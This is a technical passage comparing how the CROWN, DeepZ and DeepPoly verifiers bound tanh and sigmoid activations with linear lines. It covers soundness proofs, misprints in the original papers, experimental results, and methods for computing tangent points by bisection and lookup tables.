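For tanh on [−1, 2], the slopes at both endpoints are below the chord's slope of 0.575, so the chord is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Rescaling the tanh bounds on this interval gives an upper bound of 0.204x + 0.527 and a lower bound of 0.145x + 0.400 for the sigmoid on [−2, 4].

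For tanh on [−2, 0.3], the slope at u = 0.3 is 0.915, which exceeds the chord's slope of 0.546, so the chord is a sound upper line. The tangent line through the left endpoint touches the curve at 0.770, outside the interval. Using it instead would put the upper line 0.082 above the curve at u and increase the relaxation area from 1.14 to 1.24.

The area of 1.11 on [−1, 2] is smaller than that of any pair in the previous section. In the two-neuron network, however, CROWN's lines give a worse bound than the parallel pairs. With the upper line on z₁ and the lower line on z₂, backward substitution gives

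d ≤ 0.235x₁ + 0.699x₂ − 0.829,

which reaches 0.105 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The verifier would report "unknown", although the chord-slope pair proves d ≤ −0.217. With parallel lines x₁ cancels out, but CROWN's slopes of 0.816 and 0.582 leave part of it in the bound.

CROWN's lines can give tighter bounds for a different output. Suppose a network feeds z both into tanh and directly to its output, giving tanh(z) − 0.816z. CROWN's upper line bounds this by 0.055, the true maximum on [−1, 2], while the upper line of slope 0.575 gives a looser bound of 0.445.

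Both of CROWN's lines on [−1, 2] have the steepest of the useful slopes given earlier. The upper line reaches 1.687 at u = 2, although tanh never exceeds 1. This excess grows with u, because the upper line is the same for every u above 0.458. On [−1, 6], where the lower line is the chord, the area between CROWN's lines is 13.8, compared with 12.3 for two flat lines. CROWN's upper line is the lowest sound line through the left end, but a line that does not pass through that end can leave a smaller area.

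### Misprints in the 2018 paper

Two misprints in the text of Zhang and colleagues' paper could mislead someone implementing the method, but the tables of slopes and intercepts are correct.

The CROWN paper's text describes the curve as concave on intervals with u ≤ 0, but it is convex there. The paper's instruction to use a tangent below and the chord above is correct, but a reader who applies the rule for concave curves instead gets two unsound lines. For tanh on [−2, −0.5], the lower line would be the chord, which is up to 0.138 above the curve.

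For crossing intervals, the prose calls both tangents through the endpoints the upper line, but the one through the right endpoint should be the lower line. A program that stores both under the same name would overwrite the upper line with the lower. On [−1, 2], its "upper" line would be 0.582z − 0.199, which is 0.398 below the curve at z = 0.770. If the program used this line on both sides in the two-neuron network, it would report d ≤ −0.618, which is false because the true maximum is −0.276.

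The lines in the tables also have an unusual form, α(y + β), where y is the neuron's input, α is the slope, and β is the intercept divided by the slope. For a tangent to tanh at 10, the slope is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ and β is about 120 million. Zhang and colleagues recommend computing the intercept directly when the slope is close to 0, to avoid numerical problems.

### The 2018 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on image classifiers with four activations. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had three layers of 1,024 neurons. Zhang and colleagues measured each image's certified radius against one randomly chosen rival class. The results are averages over 100 test images, leaving out those that the network misclassified. For perturbations that may change every pixel by up to ε, they were:

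| Activation | Average certified radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02576 | 1.37 |
| tanh | 0.01182 | 1.78 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02122 | 1.76 |
| Arctan | 0.01363 | 1.77 |

The larger networks classified small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and had six layers of 2,048 neurons. The average radius was 0.00114 for ReLU and 0.00055 for both tanh and arctan. Zhang and colleagues left out the sigmoid because sigmoid networks were much less accurate.

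The experiments showed that CROWN could certify useful radii for large networks without ReLU. Zhang and colleagues report about 20% extra computing time, but this varies with the dataset. In their measurements, which also cover two other ways of measuring a perturbation, it was 16–25% on CIFAR-10 and 28–40% on MNIST.

The difference has since shrunk in at least one implementation. Zhong and colleagues timed CROWN in 2026 on MNIST networks from the same collection, checking one fixed ε per image instead of searching for the largest. With three layers of 1,024 neurons, it took 0.22 seconds for ReLU and 0.21 for both sigmoid and tanh. With four layers, it took 0.44 seconds for ReLU, 0.47 for sigmoid and 0.46 for tanh. In a separate breakdown for the three-layer networks, finding the tangent points took less than a millisecond.

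Each row in the table of radii describes a different network, so the table does not show that tanh's lines are more than twice as loose as ReLU's. Zhang and colleagues used existing ReLU networks and trained the others separately, adjusting the learning rate and weight decay until the accuracy was similar. Networks with similar accuracy can still differ in how large a perturbation it takes to change their answers. A small certified radius can therefore result from loose lines or from a network that is easy to fool.

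The certified radius can change even when CROWN's lines stay the same. Suppose we double the weights in a network's first layer and adjust its biases so that the output at an image x₀ does not change. A perturbation of ε/2 now has the same effect as a perturbation of ε had before. Every neuron receives the same interval, and CROWN draws the same lines, but the certified radius is half as large.

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the true radius, so attacks could narrow down the cause. Zhang and colleagues report attacks only for the ReLU networks, and even there the gap between the certified radius and the upper limit is wide. For the four-layer MNIST network, the average certified radius was 0.00997, while attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.1303.

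The ranking of the activations also changes with depth. The sigmoid network has a smaller radius than the ReLU network at three layers, but at four layers its radius is about twice ReLU's 0.00997. The exact four-layer sigmoid radius is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists the three-layer results for tanh, sigmoid and arctan under four layers. The radius is 0.0212 if the appendix labels are right, or 0.0202 if they are one layer too high, as the running times suggest. Measuring the effect of the lines themselves requires running different constructions on the same network and images.

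## The smallest-slope lines of DeepZ and DeepPoly

CROWN has to solve an equation numerically for every endpoint tangent. DeepZ and DeepPoly, two verifiers from ETH Zurich, avoid this by giving both lines on a crossing interval the same slope,

λ = min(φ′(l), φ′(u)).

Because the curve's slope has a single peak, λ is its smallest slope on [l, u]. A line of slope λ through the curve's left endpoint therefore stays on or below the curve over the interval, and a line of slope λ through the right endpoint stays on or above it. In the running example, λ is 0.071 and the chord's slope is 0.575, so the lines are valid bounds but far from the curve.

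### Shared noise terms

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built DeepZ on AI², an earlier zonotope verifier that had no rule for sigmoid or tanh. In a zonotope, each neuron's value has the form

α₀ + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + … + αₚεₚ,

where α₀ is the centre and each noise term εᵢ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The neurons of a layer have their own coefficients but share the noise terms.

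The two-neuron network is already in this form, because the pixel changes x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and can serve as noise terms:

z₁ = 0.5 + x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = 0.5 + x₁ − 0.5x₂.

The range of a value is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which gives 0.5 ± 1.5, or [−1, 2], for both neurons. Because the two forms share terms, subtracting the second from the first gives z₁ − z₂ = x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. The two intervals alone would allow any difference between −3 and 3. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses this cancellation to follow a network and the machine it controls through many time steps.

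The linear part of a layer preserves this form exactly. For tanh, the verifier keeps a multiple of z and covers the error with a new noise term:

tanh(z) → λz + μ₁ + μ₂ε_new.

The relaxation therefore consists of the parallel lines λz + μ₁ − μ₂ and λz + μ₁ + μ₂. Together with the vertical lines at l and u, they enclose a parallelogram that must contain the curve. The zonotope loses information because it treats the new term as independent of all the old ones, although the true error depends on z.

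Every tanh neuron adds one noise term, so a network with 784 inputs and 3,000 tanh neurons can end with 3,784 noise terms. The computation in each activation step grows in proportion to the number of terms. That number would keep growing over a long control run, so Trapiello and colleagues cap it by replacing the least important terms with new independent ones, chosen so that the new set of possible values still contains the old one.

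### DeepZ's two lines

DeepZ's upper line passes through the curve's right end and its lower line through the left end, both with slope λ:

upper line: φ(u) + λ(z − u),

lower line: φ(l) + λ(z − l).

The constant μ₁ puts the form midway between the lines, and μ₂ is half the vertical distance between them:

μ₁ = ½(φ(u) + φ(l) − λ(u + l)),

μ₂ = ½(φ(u) − φ(l) − λ(u − l)).

If l = u, DeepZ uses the single value φ(u) and adds no noise term.

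For tanh on [−1, 2], λ ≈ 0.0707. The lines are 0.071z + 0.823 and 0.071z − 0.691, with μ₁ ≈ 0.0659 and μ₂ ≈ 0.7568. In the two-neuron network, each tanh gets its own new term, ε₃ for the first and ε₄ for the second. The constants μ₁ cancel, as does x₁, and the score difference becomes

d = 0.0707x₂ + 0.7568(ε₃ − ε₄) − 1.2.

Its largest value is 0.384, so DeepZ reports "unknown". The flat lines gave 0.526. The parallel pair at the chord slope gave −0.217, which was enough for a proof.

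Backward substitution with the same two lines also gives 0.384, because when the lines are parallel, a neuron with coefficient a contributes a(λz + μ₁) + |a|μ₂ to the upper bound in both methods. The methods can differ only when the lines are not parallel, and a zonotope cannot represent such a pair of lines.

The formula for μ₂ in the DeepZ paper lacks a pair of brackets, so the factor ½ applies only to φ(u). For tanh on [−1, 2], the printed formula gives 1.032 instead of 0.757, which is loose but sound. For the sigmoid on [−2, 4], it gives 0.266 instead of 0.378, which is unsound. With the correct μ₂, DeepZ's lines touch the curve at both ends of the interval, so any smaller value excludes outputs that the neuron can produce. The area formula elsewhere in the paper has the correct grouping.

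### The minimum-area theorem

Singh and colleagues prove that DeepZ's parallelogram has the smallest area of any parallelogram whose output range is exactly [φ(l), φ(u)], the true range of the activation.

First, the condition fixes where the lines go. If their common slope s is at least 0, the highest point of the parallelogram is the upper line's value at u, and the lowest is the lower line's value at l. The condition sets these to φ(u) and φ(l), so the upper line passes through the curve's right end and the lower line through its left end. The slope can't be negative, because the lower line would then reach its lowest value, φ(l), at u and would lie above the curve at l.

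Second, soundness limits the slope. The upper line meets the curve at u, and it stays above the curve just to the left of u only if it is no steeper than the curve at u, so s ≤ φ′(u). Likewise, the lower line stays below the curve just to the right of l only if s ≤ φ′(l). Hence s can be at most λ, and every slope from 0 to λ is sound, as shown below.

Third, the area is the width of the interval times the vertical distance between the lines:

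A(s) = (u − l)(φ(u) − φ(l) − s(u − l)).

It decreases as s grows, so the steepest permitted slope, λ, gives the smallest area.

On [−1, 2] this smallest area is 3 × 1.514 ≈ 4.54. The parallel pair at the chord slope has an area of only 1.22, but this does not contradict the theorem because that pair breaks the condition. Its upper line reaches 1.354 at u = 2 and its lower line is at −0.779 at l = −1, so its output range is [−0.779, 1.354] instead of [−0.762, 0.964]. In its list of contributions, the DeepZ paper omits the condition and says only that the new transformers, its term for such rules, minimise the area. That statement is false for sigmoid and tanh without the condition.

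DeepZ does not impose the condition on ReLU. It picks the slope from 0 to 1 that minimises the area, which is the slope of ReLU's chord, u/(u − l). On [−1, 2] this slope is 2/3, and the lower line falls to −2/3 at the left end, although ReLU is never negative. If Singh and colleagues had treated tanh the same way, they would have obtained a pair of lines close to the pair with the chord's slope.

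The condition helps in some networks. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives only tanh(z). With DeepZ's lines, its pre-activation interval has the true width of 1.726, but with the chord-slope pair the width is 2.134. The advantage disappears when several neurons depend on the same inputs and their linear parts can cancel, as in the two-neuron network. A steeper slope then puts more of each tanh in the linear part that cancels and less in the independent noise.

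Shrinking the interval reduces both areas, but DeepZ's remains larger. Near 0, tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3. On a short interval [−a, a], DeepZ's lines are about 4a³/3 apart, while the lines with the chord's slope are about 4a³/(9√3) apart. The ratio of DeepZ's area to the other tends to 3√3, or about 5.2, as a approaches 0.

Later zonotope methods dropped the condition. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for training robust networks, searches for the parallelogram of smallest area and finds the sigmoid's extreme points by solving a quadratic equation. *Cert-RNN*, which propagates zonotopes through recurrent networks, introduced a tanh rule that is tighter than DeepZ's, according to its slides.

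### DeepPoly replaces one line with the chord

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepPoly, which uses backward substitution instead of a zonotope. DeepPoly bounds each activation by a lower and an upper line, which it chooses separately and which need not be parallel. The lower line is the chord if l > 0, and otherwise the line of slope λ through the left endpoint. The upper line is the chord if u ≤ 0, and otherwise the line of slope λ through the right endpoint.

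The curvature determines which end is flatter. If l > 0, the curve is concave on the interval and its slope decreases from l to u, so λ = φ′(u) and the line of slope λ through the right end is the tangent at u. If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex, so λ = φ′(l) and the lower line is the tangent at l. In both cases the line touches the curve at the endpoint farther from 0. On a crossing interval, neither line is the chord, and the two lines are the same as DeepZ's.

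| Interval | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | chord | tangent at u |
| u ≤ 0 | tangent at l | chord |
| l ≤ 0 < u | slope λ through the left end | slope λ through the right end |

On an interval on one side of 0, DeepPoly's area is exactly half of DeepZ's. The curve's two endpoints are opposite corners of DeepZ's parallelogram, so the chord is a diagonal and cuts it into two equal triangles. The curve lies entirely in one of them, and DeepPoly keeps that one. The following table compares the relaxation areas on four intervals:

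| Interval for tanh | λ | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Parallel pair at the chord slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 2] | 0.071 | 0.594 | 0.297 | 0.207 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.786 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.028 |
| [−1, 2] | 0.071 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.22 |
| [−1, 6] | 0.00002 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 7.31 |

In the last row, the right end is so far along the curve that λ is almost 0 and DeepPoly's lines are nearly flat. Both lines become flat if either end of the interval lies on a flat part of the curve, even if the curve is steep over most of the interval. Meng and colleagues identify this as DeepZ's main weakness compared with CROWN, which they say does not have this problem. However, CROWN's area on [−1, 6] is 13.8, larger than DeepZ's, because its upper line rises far above the curve.

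DeepPoly also stores an interval [φ(l), φ(u)] for each activation's output, next to the two lines. Singh and colleagues require that the lines never permit a value outside this interval, so DeepZ's condition reappears as a requirement on the stored data. The lines meet it because both are increasing, the lower line equals φ(l) at l, and the upper line equals φ(u) at u. The published proof instead uses the equation y = φ(z) for the neuron's output y, although the relaxation has replaced that equation with two inequalities. The claim is still true by the argument above. CROWN's upper line on [−1, 2] would violate the requirement, since it reaches 1.687.

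### Soundness by integration

The proof that the lines of slope λ are sound takes only a few lines. Since λ is the smallest slope on the interval, λ ≤ φ′(t) for every t in [l, u]. A smooth function is its starting value plus the integral of its slope, so for every z in [l, u]

φ(l) + λ(z − l) = φ(l) + ∫ λ dt ≤ φ(l) + ∫ φ′(t) dt = φ(z),

with both integrals running from l to z. The left-hand side is the lower line. For the upper line, the same comparison runs backwards from the right end:

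φ(u) − λ(u − z) = φ(u) − ∫ λ dt ≥ φ(u) − ∫ φ′(t) dt = φ(z),

where the integrals now run from z to u. The lines of slope λ need nothing more, and the chord cases follow from the definition of a concave or convex function.

This proof uses the S-shape only to show that the smallest slope, λ, is at one of the ends. Unlike the proof for CROWN's endpoint tangents, it needs no tangent point and no comparison of cases inside a crossing interval. It also covers every slope below λ, which completes the second step of the minimum-area theorem. An implementation that slightly underestimates λ therefore gets looser but still sound lines, and both papers use this kind of margin in their floating-point versions.

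The DeepZ and DeepPoly papers each state the curvature condition backwards in one place. A footnote in the DeepZ paper defines an S-shaped function as one whose second derivative is at most 0 if and only if the input is to the left of some point. Such a function is concave first and then convex, the opposite of sigmoid and tanh. The cubic z³ fits this definition, but its slope is smallest in the middle of a crossing interval instead of at the ends. On [−1, 1], its slope is 3 at both ends. The cubic rises by 2 over this interval and a line of slope 3 rises by 6, so DeepZ's formula puts the "upper" line 4 below the "lower" one. The DeepPoly paper gives the correct condition where it defines the rule but reverses it at the start of the soundness proof. The same sentence of the proof then correctly describes the curve as convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so the error does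 not affect the argument.

### What the rule saves

Once the program has computed tanh(l) and tanh(u), DeepPoly's lines take only a few more arithmetic operations. The slopes of tanh at the ends of the interval are 1 − tanh²(l) and 1 − tanh²(u), λ is the smaller of them, and each intercept takes one multiplication and one subtraction. The method requires no search, iteration limit or tolerance, and the amount of computation is the same for every interval. The sigmoid takes equally little computation because its slope, σ(1 − σ), can also be calculated from its value.

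The parallel pair at the chord slope can also be computed without a search, because its equal-slope points have closed formulas. This takes only a square root and a logarithm more than the smallest-slope rule, so that rule saves little time. Its remaining advantages are the exact output range and the shorter proof.

Computing the lines is a small part of DeepPoly's total computation. Singh and colleagues identify the backward substitution that finds each neuron's interval as the most computationally intensive step.

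### The 2018 and 2019 experiments

In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues used the first 100 test images of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and set a time limit of ten minutes per run. Some networks had ordinary training, while others had adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for harmful perturbations of the training images and trains the network to resist them. The paper gives these results in its text for sigmoid and tanh:

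| Dataset | Network | Activation | ε | Verified by DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, 3,010 hidden units | sigmoid | 0.03 | 74% |
| MNIST | fully connected, 3,010 hidden units | tanh | 0.03 | 74% |
| MNIST | convolutional, 4,804 hidden units | sigmoid | 0.1 | 82% |
| MNIST | convolutional, 4,804 hidden units | tanh | 0.1 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected, 3,010 hidden units | sigmoid | 0.0012 | 82% |
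| CIFAR-10 | fully connected, 3,010 hidden units | tanh | 0.0012 | 46% |

The fully connected MNIST networks in the table were trained with PGD using perturbations of up to 0.3. For CIFAR-10, the training perturbations were up to 0.0078 for the sigmoid network and 0.0313 for the tanh network. The paper's text gives ε = 0.012 for CIFAR-10, but the plot's axis ends at 0.0012, so the text is probably missing a zero.

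Average running times were at most 35 seconds for the fully connected MNIST networks, 22 seconds for the convolutional ones and 90 seconds for CIFAR-10. These times hardly depended on ε. A sigmoid or tanh neuron adds a noise term on every interval of positive width, whereas a ReLU neuron adds one only if its interval crosses 0, which happens more often as ε grows.

The sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, so any sigmoid network can be rewritten as a tanh network with different weights, and DeepZ's lines rescale in the same way. The large gap between sigmoid and tanh on the convolutional networks must therefore come from the weights that training produced, not from DeepZ's lines suiting the sigmoid better.

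In the 2019 paper, Singh and colleagues ran both verifiers on the same networks. They again took the first 100 MNIST test images, but counted only those that the network classified correctly. Both networks were fully connected, had six hidden layers and 3,010 hidden units, and were trained with PGD. On the sigmoid network at ε = 0.03, DeepPoly verified 80% of the images and DeepZ 23%. On the tanh network at ε = 0.015, DeepPoly verified 94% and DeepZ 1%. DeepPoly was also more than twice as fast, averaging at most 15 seconds against at most 35 for DeepZ.

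These differences are surprisingly large for two methods that use the same lines on every interval that crosses 0. If all intervals crossed 0, they would compute the same bounds in exact arithmetic, because backward substitution and zonotopes agree when the lines are parallel. DeepPoly's advantage must therefore start at neurons whose intervals lie on one side of 0, where its chord halves the area between the lines. Tighter lines there also narrow the intervals in later layers, which makes those intervals less likely to cross 0.

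The percentage of images DeepZ verifies depends heavily on the network. On sigmoid networks with the same number of units and at the same ε of 0.03, it verified 74% of images in the 2018 paper and 23% in the 2019 paper. Leaving out misclassified images can only raise the percentage, so the networks must have differed. The two papers' verified percentages are therefore not comparable. Neither paper tested its sigmoid and tanh lines against CROWN's.

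### The rule in current code

BoundLab (2026), a framework for building neural network verifiers, still uses the smallest-slope lines for tanh on crossing intervals. It computes the slope of tanh at each end of the interval, takes the smaller one, and draws the upper line through the right end and the lower line through the left. According to a comment in the code, this relaxation is sound but not the tightest possible.

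When the interval lies on one side of 0, BoundLab combines the chord with the tangent at the interval's midpoint, instead of DeepPoly's tangent at the outer endpoint. On [0.5, 2] this reduces the area from 0.297 to 0.20. It requires one more evaluation of tanh but still no search.

The same comment calls the whole scheme the common CROWN envelope, although the CROWN paper uses endpoint tangents or chords on intervals that cross 0. On the running example, the area between BoundLab's lines is 4.54, the same as DeepZ's and about four times the 1.11 of the original CROWN lines. Anyone comparing tanh results labelled "CROWN" from different tools therefore has to check which lines each tool uses when an interval crosses 0.

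## Finding tangent points by bisection and from precomputed tables

CROWN needs a tangent point for every endpoint tangent, and a verifier may draw thousands of these lines for one image. For the lower line on a crossing interval [l, u], the verifier has to find the t ≤ 0 that solves

φ′(t) = (φ(u) − φ(t))/(u − t).

A method that finds tangent points for lower lines of tanh also works for upper lines and for the sigmoid. The upper line's tangent point for a left end l is the negative of the lower line's tangent point for a right end −l. The sigmoid's tangent point for a right end u is twice the tanh tangent point for u/2.

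### Why there is no formula for t

For tanh, multiplying both sides by (u − t)cosh²(t) turns the equation into

u − t = tanh(u) cosh²(t) − sinh(t) cosh(t).

The unknown t appears by itself on the left side of the equation and inside exponentials on the right, so ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. Equal-slope points have closed formulas because the slope is known in advance. For a tangent through an endpoint, one point on the line is known but the slope is not, so the verifier has to search for t numerically.

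### One comparison decides whether a tangent is sound

Take the tangent at any point d ≤ 0. Its height at the right end of the interval is

K(d) = φ(d) + φ′(d)(u − d).

This tangent is a sound lower line on [l, u] exactly when K(d) ≤ φ(u). If the inequality fails, the line is above the curve at u. If it holds, the line is on or below the curve on the whole interval. For z ≤ 0, the curve is convex, so it lies on or above the tangent. From 0 to u, the curve is concave, so it lies on or above the segment that joins its points at 0 and u. The tangent is on or below both of those points, so it is also on or below the segment and therefore the curve.

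The height K(d) increases as d moves towards 0, since its derivative φ″(d)(u − d) is positive for negative d. At the exact tangent point t, K(t) = φ(u), so every point to the left of t passes the test and every point between t and 0 fails it.

### Bisection from the sound side

Bisection keeps a bracket [a, b] around t, where the tangent at a passes the test and the tangent at b fails it:

1. Start with a = l and b = 0.
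2. Compute the midpoint d = (a + b)/2 and the height K(d).
3. If K(d) ≤ φ(u), replace a by d. Otherwise, replace b by d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return a.

Finding the first bracket, [l, 0], needs no extra computation. CROWN uses an endpoint tangent for the lower line only when the chord fails, which is equivalent to K(l) < φ(u), so l already passes the test. The point 0 fails it because the curve is concave to the right of 0 and therefore lies below its tangent at 0.

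On the running example, tanh on [−1, 2], the curve's height at the right end is tanh(2) ≈ 0.9640. The first eight steps are:

| Step | Bracket | Midpoint | Tangent's height at 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 0] | −0.5 | 1.5040 | fails |
| 2 | [−1, −0.5] | −0.75 | 1.0055 | fails |
| 3 | [−1, −0.75] | −0.875 | 0.7466 | passes |
| 4 | [−0.875, −0.75] | −0.8125 | 0.8754 | passes |
| 5 | [−0.8125, −0.75] | −0.78125 | 0.9403 | passes |
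| 6 | [−0.78125, −0.75] | −0.765625 | 0.9729 | fails |
| 7 | [−0.78125, −0.765625] | −0.7734 | 0.9566 | passes |
| 8 | [−0.7734, −0.765625] | −0.7695 | 0.9648 | fails |

The exact tangent point is about −0.76988. After eight steps, bisection returns −0.7734, and the tangent there is 0.0074 below the curve at u = 2. The relaxation area grows from 1.113 to 1.123, and in the two-neuron network the upper bound on d rises from 0.105 to 0.109. Stopping after three steps would return −0.875 and give a bound of 0.245. Both bounds are valid but looser than the one from the exact tangent point.

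The midpoint of the last bracket, −0.7715, is closer to the exact point than −0.7734. It is also sound, but the algorithm has not tested it, and the midpoint after step 7 was unsound. Bisection guarantees soundness by returning a point that has passed the test, even if a closer estimate is available.

Each step halves the bracket. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77, so K changes by at most 0.77(u − l) per unit of d. On [−1, 2], the gap at the right end is therefore at most 2.31/2^k after k steps, or about two millionths after 20 steps. This bound assumes exact arithmetic; with a rounding error in the comparison, the search can accept a point slightly to the right of t.

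Stopping early can also reduce the area. For the upper line on the same interval, bisection from the bracket [0, 2] first tests 1 and then 0.5, and both pass. The tangent at 0.5 is 0.044 above the curve at the left end, where the endpoint tangent would touch the curve. But it is lower than the endpoint tangent on the right, and the total area is 0.002 smaller.

Bisection also works for activations that are not S-shaped. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses binary search to find endpoint tangents for the sine and for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For GeLU on a crossing interval, one search finds the tangent through the left end and another finds the tangent through the right end. Every tangent point between the two results gives a sound lower line.

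### Why Newton's method needs a correction

Newton's method usually reaches t in far fewer steps. It approximates K by a straight line at the current guess d and moves to the point where that straight line equals φ(u):

new d = d − (K(d) − φ(u))/(φ″(d)(u − d)).

Starting from −1 on the running example, Newton's method gives −0.75733 after one step and −0.7698790 after two, while the exact point is −0.7698795. Bisection needs about 20 steps for similar accuracy. But both Newton guesses are to the right of t, so they are unsound: at u = 2, the first tangent is 0.026 above the curve and the second is a millionth above it. A program that stops when successive guesses barely change would accept such a point.

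More steps reduce this excess but do not change its sign. Near t, K curves slightly upwards as a function of d, so its linear approximation lies below it and reaches φ(u) to the right of t. In exact arithmetic, every Newton step close to t therefore lands on the unsound side. On other intervals K can curve downwards, and Newton's method then approaches t from the left.

Newton's method can also leave the region. On [−3, 2], K is so flat at the left end that a first step from there goes to about 16.5, far past 0. Bisection on the same interval cannot leave [−3, 0], and the wider bracket adds fewer than two steps.

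A verifier can still use Newton's method if it takes only the slope from the result and then computes a sound intercept by exact shifting. For a lower line whose slope comes from the tangent at d, with d inside the interval, the verifier needs to check only d and u, so the intercept is the smaller of φ(d) − φ′(d)d and φ(u) − φ′(d)u. In the running example, this lowers the second Newton line by a millionth. Alternatively, a program could run Newton's method inside a bracket and return the last point that passed the test.

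### Building a table for every right end

The tangent point for the lower line depends on the right end u but not on l. A verifier can therefore compute it in advance for a grid of u values and store the results in a one-dimensional table. With a spacing of 0.01, the table has entries for u = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to a chosen limit. The table depends only on the activation, so the same one works for every network that uses tanh.

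When the program builds the table, it has no left end l to use as the first sound point. It can find a sound point by trying d = −1, −2, −4 and so on until the tangent at d passes the test at u. This search always ends because the tangent flattens as d decreases, and its height at u approaches −1, which is below the curve. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* describes a similar search in CROWN, which multiplies a starting point until the line is valid and then uses binary search to move the point back towards 0.

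Tanh needs very few doublings. The tangent at −1 is a valid lower bound for every u up to about 3.18, the tangent at −2 for u up to about 25.8, and the tangent at −4 for u up to almost 1,487. The exact tangent point moves away from 0 roughly in proportion to the logarithm of u. It is near −1.55 for u = 10, −2.66 for u = 100 and −3.80 for u = 1,000.

The program can bisect all the entries at once. It keeps one array of sound points and one of unsound points, each with a position for every grid value of u. Each step computes all the midpoints, evaluates tanh on the whole array and replaces one end of each bracket according to the result. All entries take the same number of steps, so they finish together. Extra steps cannot make an entry unsound, because the program stores a point in the sound array only if it has passed the test.

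### Why a lookup has to round away from 0

Suppose the verifier needs a lower line for u = 1.234. The table has entries for 1.23 and 1.24 but nothing in between. The verifier can soundly use the entry for 1.24, by the following argument.

Let g be a grid point with g ≥ u, and let d be its stored tangent point. The tangent at d passes the test at g, so it is on or below the curve for every z ≤ g. Since u ≤ g, this includes all of [l, u], and the tangent is a sound lower bound there.

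Rounding u down removes this protection. The line for an exact entry g < u crosses the curve at g, where it is steeper than the curve. The curve keeps flattening to the right of g, so the line is above it at u. Rounding to the nearest grid point fails whenever that point is below u, which happens for half of all possible values.

Interpolating between the entries can fail too, although it gives a much more accurate tangent point. The four choices for u = 1.234 compare as follows:

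| Source of the tangent point | Tangent point | Slope | Line minus tanh at 1.234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | −0.544617 | 0.7535 | 0 |
| Entry for 1.24 | −0.546712 | 0.7519 | −0.0028 |
| Entry for 1.23, the nearest | −0.543217 | 0.7546 | +0.0019 |
| Interpolation | −0.544615 | 0.7535 | +0.0000026 |

A sound lower line needs a value of 0 or less in the last column. Interpolation fails because the tangent point moves away from 0 more and more slowly as u grows, so a straight line between two entries gives a point slightly too close to 0. The error is so small that a test on sampled inputs would probably miss it.

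On [−1, 1.234], the exact lower line and CROWN's upper line give a relaxation area of 0.331. Replacing the exact lower line with the table's line for 1.24 increases the area by 0.0023, or 0.7%. The loss has an upper limit for every interval. The stored line touches or nearly touches the curve at g, and between g and u the gap grows no faster than the line's slope. That slope is at most 1 for tanh, so with exact entries the gap at u is at most g − u, which is less than the grid spacing. Halving the spacing halves this limit and doubles the number of entries.

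For upper lines, as for lower lines, the verifier rounds the endpoint away from 0 to the next grid point. If the left end is −1.234, it uses the entry for −1.24, which it can get by changing the sign of the stored point for 1.24. If the endpoint is already on the grid, its own entry is enough, though moving one point further would still be sound.

Exact shifting is another option here, as it is with Newton's method. If the verifier keeps only the slope of the stored tangent and recomputes the intercept, it can round to the nearest entry or interpolate between entries. This requires one more comparison with the curve at u, and a poor entry then only makes the line looser.

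### The ends of the table

Rounding can move the tangent point just outside the interval. On [−0.545, 1.234], for example, the exact tangent point, −0.5446, is inside the interval, but the table entry for 1.24 is −0.5467, which is to the left of l. The tangent at the stored point is sound, but the tangent at l is tighter. If the chord fails as a lower line, the tangent at l is sound too, so the verifier can use whichever of l and the stored point is closer to 0.

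A right end beyond the last entry needs different treatment, because that entry belongs to a smaller u and using it would amount to rounding down. The tangent at l is still available, but it can be loose. If a table ended at 1.5, the running example would have to use the tangent at −1 as its lower line, and the area would rise from 1.11 to 1.78. A program can avoid most of this loss by running ordinary bisection for the few affected neurons. It can also keep one default point that is sound over a longer range, such as −2 for every u up to 25.

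A high limit takes little memory. A table up to 10 with a spacing of 0.01 has 1,000 entries and takes 4 kilobytes at four bytes each. Extending it to 100 brings the total to 40 kilobytes. For tanh or the sigmoid, one table is enough for both the upper and lower lines, but an activation without their symmetry needs two.

### When a table saves time

A precomputed table is of little use when verifying a single image. In Zhong and colleagues' timings for three-layer networks, even an instant lookup would have saved less than half a percent of CROWN's running time.

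Verifiers that process many problems together have more to gain. auto_LiRPA is the core bound-propagation library of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024. The library represents a network as a graph of PyTorch operations and computes bounds for the nodes on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU is fastest when it applies the same operation to a large array. Table lookup can run this way, and so can bisection if it uses a fixed number of steps.

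Bisection still takes more work than a table lookup. For a layer of 1,024 tanh neurons and a batch of 500 subproblems, each with its own intervals, 25 bisection steps evaluate tanh 12.8 million times if every interval needs a lower endpoint tangent. A table replaces these evaluations with 512,000 index calculations and memory reads, followed by one tanh evaluation per line to obtain the slope and intercept. If the table also stores the slope and intercept, that evaluation is unnecessary. Backward substitution through the same layer involves large matrix products in either case, so the choice of method affects total running time less than it affects these counts.

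Tables save the most time when intervals change often and the verifier cannot reuse the old lines. This happens in a binary search for the certified radius, and when the verifier splits an interval and bounds the activation separately on each part.

### GenBaB's table of splitting points

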